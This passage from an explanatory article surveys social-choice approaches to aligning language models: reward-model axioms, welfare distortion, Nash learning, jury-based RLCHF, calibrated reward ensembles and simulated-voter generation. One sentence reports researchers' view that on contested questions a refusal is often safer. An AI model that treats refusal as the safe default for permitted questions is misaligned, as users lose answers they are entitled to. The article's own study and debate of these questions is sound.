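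A more serious objection, raised by Halpern and colleagues, is that a reward model with good properties need not produce a policy that has them. Suppose everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$, and the reward model correctly scores $y$ higher by 0.1. If the original model gave $y'$ 90% of the time, then after training with $\beta=1$ it still gives $y'$ about 89% of the time. The reward model satisfies the axiom, but users mostly get the response that nobody prefers. Axioms for reward models are therefore useful for finding faults, but a method that satisfies them all could still serve people badly.

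### Welfare as a rival standard

One alternative is to judge a method by how well off the trained policy leaves people on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average welfare and the average welfare the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 5 means the method might deliver only a fifth of what was possible. Procaccia also helped develop this standard, in a 2006 paper with Rosenschein on voting.

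The analysis gives each annotator a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. An annotator with utilities $u(y)$ and $u(y')$ picks $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(y')))$, where $\eta$ measures how closely choices follow utilities. At $\eta=0$ people choose at random. At $\eta=5$ someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first more than 99% of the time.

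Gölz and colleagues compare standard RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no reward model. It sets up a game between two policies. Each produces a response, and its payoff is the share of annotators who prefer that response. The aim is to find the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. For the 23 voters, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, this policy gives B 64% of the time, A 27%, and C, the Borda winner, 9%. No other policy can beat it on average.

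| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift from the original model | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Between about $\eta$ and order $\eta^2$ | At least exponential in $\eta$, and in some settings unbounded |
| Nash learning | About $\eta/2$ | About $\eta/2$ |

These are approximations for large $\eta$. No method can guarantee better than about $\eta/2$ if each annotator supplies only one comparison, so Nash learning is as good as possible by this standard. At $\eta=10$, Nash learning guarantees roughly a fifth of the best achievable welfare, while standard RLHF can fall to a tenth or lower even without a limit on drift.

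Distortion has the advantage of measuring the policy people actually use and how badly it fails, whereas a method can only pass or fail an axiom. But it requires assumptions that axioms don't, such as a common scale for different people's utilities. Gölz and colleagues also analyse one prompt at a time and let every response have its own score, which leaves out the shared parameters that caused the unanimity failure. Nash learning doesn't pass every axiom either. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies don't affect it, but near-copies can, however close they are.

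Average welfare can also be high while a minority is badly served. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) applies the welfare standard at the level of groups. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds welfare to Ge and colleagues' linear model and shows that maximising it there amounts to optimising a linear function over a convex set. This formulation also makes it easy to replace average welfare with other social goals.

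## Whose values count, and how the 2024 position paper answers

Axioms and welfare measures both take the set of annotators as given. If the 100 annotators in the car keys example had all been over 80, the majority might have taken the opposite view, and no voting rule could have corrected for that. The position paper by Vincent Conitzer, Stuart Russell and ten others, the source of the 23-voter example, treats the choice of whom to consult as part of the problem. Its final version is titled *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*.

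The position paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, about three months after Procaccia and his co-authors began working on their axioms. Ge and colleagues list it with two other position papers that "conceptually support" their work but contain no technical results. The position paper cites Ge and colleagues when it criticises the hidden aggregation in RLHF. Conitzer and Procaccia had co-edited the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* years earlier, so the large overlap between the two projects isn't surprising.

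### Who is asked

Conitzer and colleagues start from a stakeholder population, meaning everyone an AI system will affect. Developers can't question all of them, but could draw a representative sample using methods like those Procaccia helped develop for citizens' assemblies. Stakeholders could also elect representatives, or delegate their say to someone who may delegate it again (liquid democracy). Small children and animals would need others to speak for them. In practice, recruitment has been more casual, and researchers have often hired annotators through online marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork.

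The theorems in Procaccia's papers on axioms hold for any group of annotators, so a developer could satisfy every axiom with 100 annotators from one town. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 survey that a reward model must generalise from the sampled annotators to a broader population of users, as well as to new prompts and responses.

Procaccia's later work with researchers at Meta includes a theorem about this step. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, study how to choose a short list of $k$ answers that represents a population of $n_H$ people in proportion to their views. They prove that a list that is fair to a random sample of

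$$n=\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2kn_H}{\delta}$$

people is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, approximately fair to the whole population. Here $\varepsilon$ is the slack in group size. With ten places on the list and $\varepsilon=0.03$, a group needs 13% of the population to be sure of a place, instead of 10%. At 95% probability, the formula gives about 14,200 people for a country of 330 million and about 16,000 for a world of 8 billion. (The paper puts the second figure at roughly 9,000, which matches a slack of 0.04.) The guarantee is also looser about how closely an answer must fit a group's views. Above all, the theorem needs a random sample, and people who sign up for paid annotation aren't one.

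### Whether everyone counts equally

A voting rule is anonymous if swapping two voters' ballots never changes the result, which rules out giving anyone extra weight. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that AI developers should always insist on anonymity, though they leave the matter open. Some evaluators have more experience than others, and some influence each other, so their opinions aren't independent.

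Their doubts are most persuasive on questions of fact, where giving more weight to accurate people makes the group more accurate. An expert on road accidents knows more than most people about the danger an 82-year-old driver poses, but has no special authority on how much the driver's independence is worth.

Ge and colleagues weight annotators equally in their theorems. But the vote at 412 Food Rescue gave employees far more weight than donors, so equal weight seems to be more a feature of the mathematical model than a principle Procaccia always follows. Standard RLHF doesn't guarantee equal weight, because its loss sums over comparisons rather than people. An annotator who judges 500 pairs has 50 times as many votes as one who judges 10. Someone giving feedback online might also take part several times under different names. Conitzer and colleagues point to an existing axiom, false-name-proofness,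 which requires that nobody can gain by doing so.

### An explicit vote during training

The position paper proposes making the vote a visible step, under the name reinforcement learning from collective human feedback (RLCHF). In the simpler version, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, a voting rule merges the rankings into one, and developers fit the reward model to the merged ranking. In the other version, developers train a model $\psi$ to predict how a person with characteristics $f_i$ would rate a response. They apply it to $N$ profiles that resemble the stakeholder population and combine the predicted ratings using a rule $W$, such as the average:

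$$r(x,y)=W\big(\psi(x,f_1,y),\ldots,\psi(x,f_N,y)\big)$$

This closely resembles virtual democracy, except that it uses profiles in place of models of particular people.

Most of Procaccia's theorems concern the voting rule implicit in existing loss functions, but they also show the limits of an explicit vote. If developers use the jury version with the Copeland rule and a linear reward model, the model may be unable to reproduce the jury's merged ranking, so fitting the model changes the ranking. The final ranking still depends only on which response the majority prefers in each pair, and Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule of that kind sometimes violates unanimity. The public could inspect the jury's vote and still not know how the reward model differs from it.

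Both groups of researchers worry about near-duplicate options. In the position paper's example, 52% of a dinner party prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first choices. Duplication hurts an option when the winner is whichever has the most first choices, but it can help under Borda. The position paper warned about Borda's problem with near-duplicates before Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang published their repair.

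The position paper pays more attention to how annotators behave. Suppose two evaluators rate a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. The average is 5, but the third evaluator can lower it to 4, closer to 3, by reporting 0. If developers use the median instead, the result is 6 either way. Changing the rule can remove a particular incentive to lie, though every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonesty. None of the axioms in Ge and colleagues' paper deals with dishonest reporting.

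Honest annotators cause difficulties too. Conitzer and colleagues cite research in which people became indecisive when asked about kidney allocation, because their answers had moral implications. Developers could try to correct for such effects, but that assumes people have underlying "true" values, which may not exist. Such corrections would also give developers a pretext for removing feedback they find inconvenient.

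### One answer or several

The methods described so far produce one ranking for everybody. The position paper also discusses multi-winner rules, which choose a small set of responses that a chatbot could present as a list. Or developers could build several AI systems for different groups, much as friends who can't agree on a restaurant might split up. They could define the groups in advance, for example by country, or after seeing the feedback.

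Conitzer and colleagues see drawbacks in using separate systems. Doing so may divide people unnecessarily, a national government may need a single system for all its citizens, and AI systems with different goals may come into conflict. Separate systems also wouldn't help other road users, who share the road with the father whichever chatbot his family consults.

Procaccia has worked on a related idea within pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reflect several conflicting views instead of one merged view. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small ensemble. Each reward model $r_j$ has a weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the reward models that prefer $y$ have the same total weight as the share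 of annotators who prefer it:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\left[r_j(x,y)>r_j(x,y')\right]=P(y\succ y')$$

In the car keys example, two reward models are enough. One ranks the responses as the 60 do and has weight 0.6, while the other ranks them as the 40 do and has weight 0.4. Developers would then train a separate policy on each.

The method doesn't need information about who the annotators are. The researchers avoided sorting people into groups because demographic and ideological traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. This is also a reason to be cautious about the version of RLCHF that predicts ratings from profiles.

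Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known percentages (assuming P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists do). An approximately calibrated ensemble can be small, because an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ requires only on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ reward models. In practice, the researchers add reward models one at a time, train each on the error left by the earlier ones, and then readjust all the weights. They tested this method on four datasets.

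| Dataset | Pairs | Source of judgments | Judgments per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Scores from models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.6 | 84% |

Ensembles of two to four reward models already had a lower error on prompts held back from training than any single ranking could achieve. (On a pair that divides people 60–40, a single ranking has a squared error of at least $0.4^2=0.16$.) The gains tapered off at around six models.

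This comparison uses only the order of the scores. An ordinary reward model can also represent a 60–40 split through the gap between two scores, until policy training exaggerates the split. The case for an ensemble therefore depends on the policies it would produce, which the researchers tested only indirectly. They had the reward models rank 100 sampled responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed within each ensemble, though least for the Reddit summaries.

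An ensemble can match the annotators' split on every pair of responses and still get their first choices wrong, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose half the annotators rank the responses *Take the keys*, *Test first*, *Let him decide*, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair is then split 50–50. An ensemble that puts half its weight on the ranking *Test first*, *Take the keys*, *Let him decide* and half on its reverse produces the same splits, so it is perfectly calibrated. But half its weight is on a ranking topped by *Test first*, which is no annotator's first choice. Detecting the mistake would require richer data, such as rankings of three or more responses.

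Developers could have a chatbot show an answer from each of the resulting policies, merge the answers into a consensus statement, use the policy that best fits a user's stated preferences, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight. With random choice, two families who asked about the car keys might get opposite advice. Halpern and colleagues think random choice is most useful for creative work, and say that on highly contested questions a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

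They also prove that developers can remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. This could keep out extreme views, but it is another decision about whose values count. The measure counts disagreements, so it can't distinguish a dangerous view from a merely unpopular one.

### Simulated voters at the moment of use

The position paper's most radical suggestion was to hold the vote when a user sends a prompt. A language model would write many candidate responses, simulated evaluators would vote, and the user would see the winner. According to Kraiczy and colleagues, Rachel Freedman, one of the paper's authors, proposed a similar system in 2026. Procaccia's recent work also moves the choice to this stage, but selects a set of views instead of a winner. It builds on *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), which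 Procaccia co-wrote. That paper used language models to summarise survey answers about abortion policy in a proportionally representative set of statements. In May 2026, Procaccia gave a talk titled "No Generation Without Representation" at the Bellairs Workshop on Social Choice and Learning.

In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (2026), Milli, Berker and colleagues, including Procaccia, propose simulation-augmented generation. They argue that when a question about what someone ought to do has no true answer, the main danger is that a model steers users instead of helping them form their own views. In their proposal, the model chooses a reference population suited to the prompt, questions simulations of individuals from it, and combines their answers into a response.

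Kraiczy and colleagues work out which simulations to question, since running thousands for every prompt would be too slow. If the list has $k$ places and the pool has $n$ people, any $n/k$ people who agree closely enough are entitled to one place, and a group twice as large is entitled to two. The algorithm gives everyone a budget of 1 and sets the price of a place at $n/k$. At first people support only the answers closest to their own views, and the algorithm gradually lets them support answers further away. Once an answer's supporters have enough left between them to buy a place, the algorithm adds the answer to the list and charges them for it.

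Suppose 60 of 100 simulated people answer *Take the keys* and 40 answer *Test first*. If there are five places, a group needs 20 people for each place, so the 60 get three places and the 40 get two. If there are only two places, a group needs 50 people for each, so the 40 are no longer guaranteed one.

This threshold mattered in one of the paper's examples, about whether pension fund managers may consider ethical or political factors. About 80% of the simulated participants said yes. With four places on the list, a group needed 25% to be sure of one, so the dissenters were not guaranteed a place. Two simpler methods, random selection and a standard clustering algorithm, included dissenters anyway and failed the proportionality test, because that left the majority with too few places. A user who wanted to hear the main arguments on each side might still have preferred the lists that failed.

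The researchers tested the method on simulations of 310 Americans who had discussed the 2024 campus protests and of Reddit users who judge strangers' personal conflicts. For every list length from three to ten, it passed the proportionality test more often than the two simpler methods, though its pass rate fell as the list grew. The tests did not measure how well the simulations represented real people. The researchers left merging the chosen answers into a final response for later work.

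The model now picks the population, so who gets asked is again an issue. For a question about military service, the population might be the user's country. For the question about the car keys, it could be local drivers, families with elderly parents or people over 80, and these groups might well give different answers. Kraiczy and colleagues want the response to report whose viewpoints it reflects, which would at least let the user object.

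### Objections to both approaches

Some critics think preferences are the wrong thing to collect. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences fail to capture much of the content of human values. They would align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. Comparisons do lose a lot, including annotators' reasons. One annotator may choose *Test first* out of fairness to the father and another to avoid a family row, but the data record the same vote for both.

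The position paper can accommodate more of this criticism than Procaccia's work on axioms, which uses only rankings. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that evaluators could write free-form opinions, or justify each ranking by citing principles from a fixed list. An AI system would then learn to rate responses by each principle separately, with each principle treated as a voter. Negotiated standards also need some way of settling disagreements, so the objection changes what people vote on more than it removes the need to vote. But people can change their minds during negotiation when they hear each other's reasons, and a rule that takes fixed rankings as input doesn't account for that.

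Another worry is that voting theory doesn't transfer directly to RLHF. Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, identify differences between the two settings that may change what well-known theorems imply. Ge and colleagues count this among the papers that support theirs, and their own results show that the worry is justified. The Kemeny rule, for example, chooses the ranking with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with voters. It respects unanimity in an ordinary election, but not when limited to rankings that a linear reward model can produce. Enforcing unanimity then makes the rule fail consistency. Researchers therefore have to re-prove the old results under the new conditions, as Ge and colleagues began to do for linear reward models.

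The strongest practical objection is that developers increasingly train models on written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model revises its responses to fit a list of principles, then uses those principles to choose between pairs of responses, and its choices train the reward model. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training older Claude models on documents about Anthropic's constitution helped reduce misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas.

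Halpern and colleagues reply in their survey that a constitution is itself made by aggregating preferences over principles, and that someone still has to use discretion when the principles conflict. The position paper illustrates the difficulty with three evaluators who agree that a model should give a response only if it is both safe and helpful. One thinks a particular response is safe but unhelpful, another thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and the third thinks it is both. A majority finds the response safe and a majority finds it helpful, but a majority also thinks the model shouldn't give it.

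The reply is right about conflicts between principles, but Procaccia's theorems still don't apply to every kind of training. Training on documents involves no pairwise loss, so the Borda theorem doesn't apply to that step. And if a few employees write the constitution, it aggregates only their views. Conitzer and colleagues quote the developers of Constitutional AI saying they chose their original principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way".
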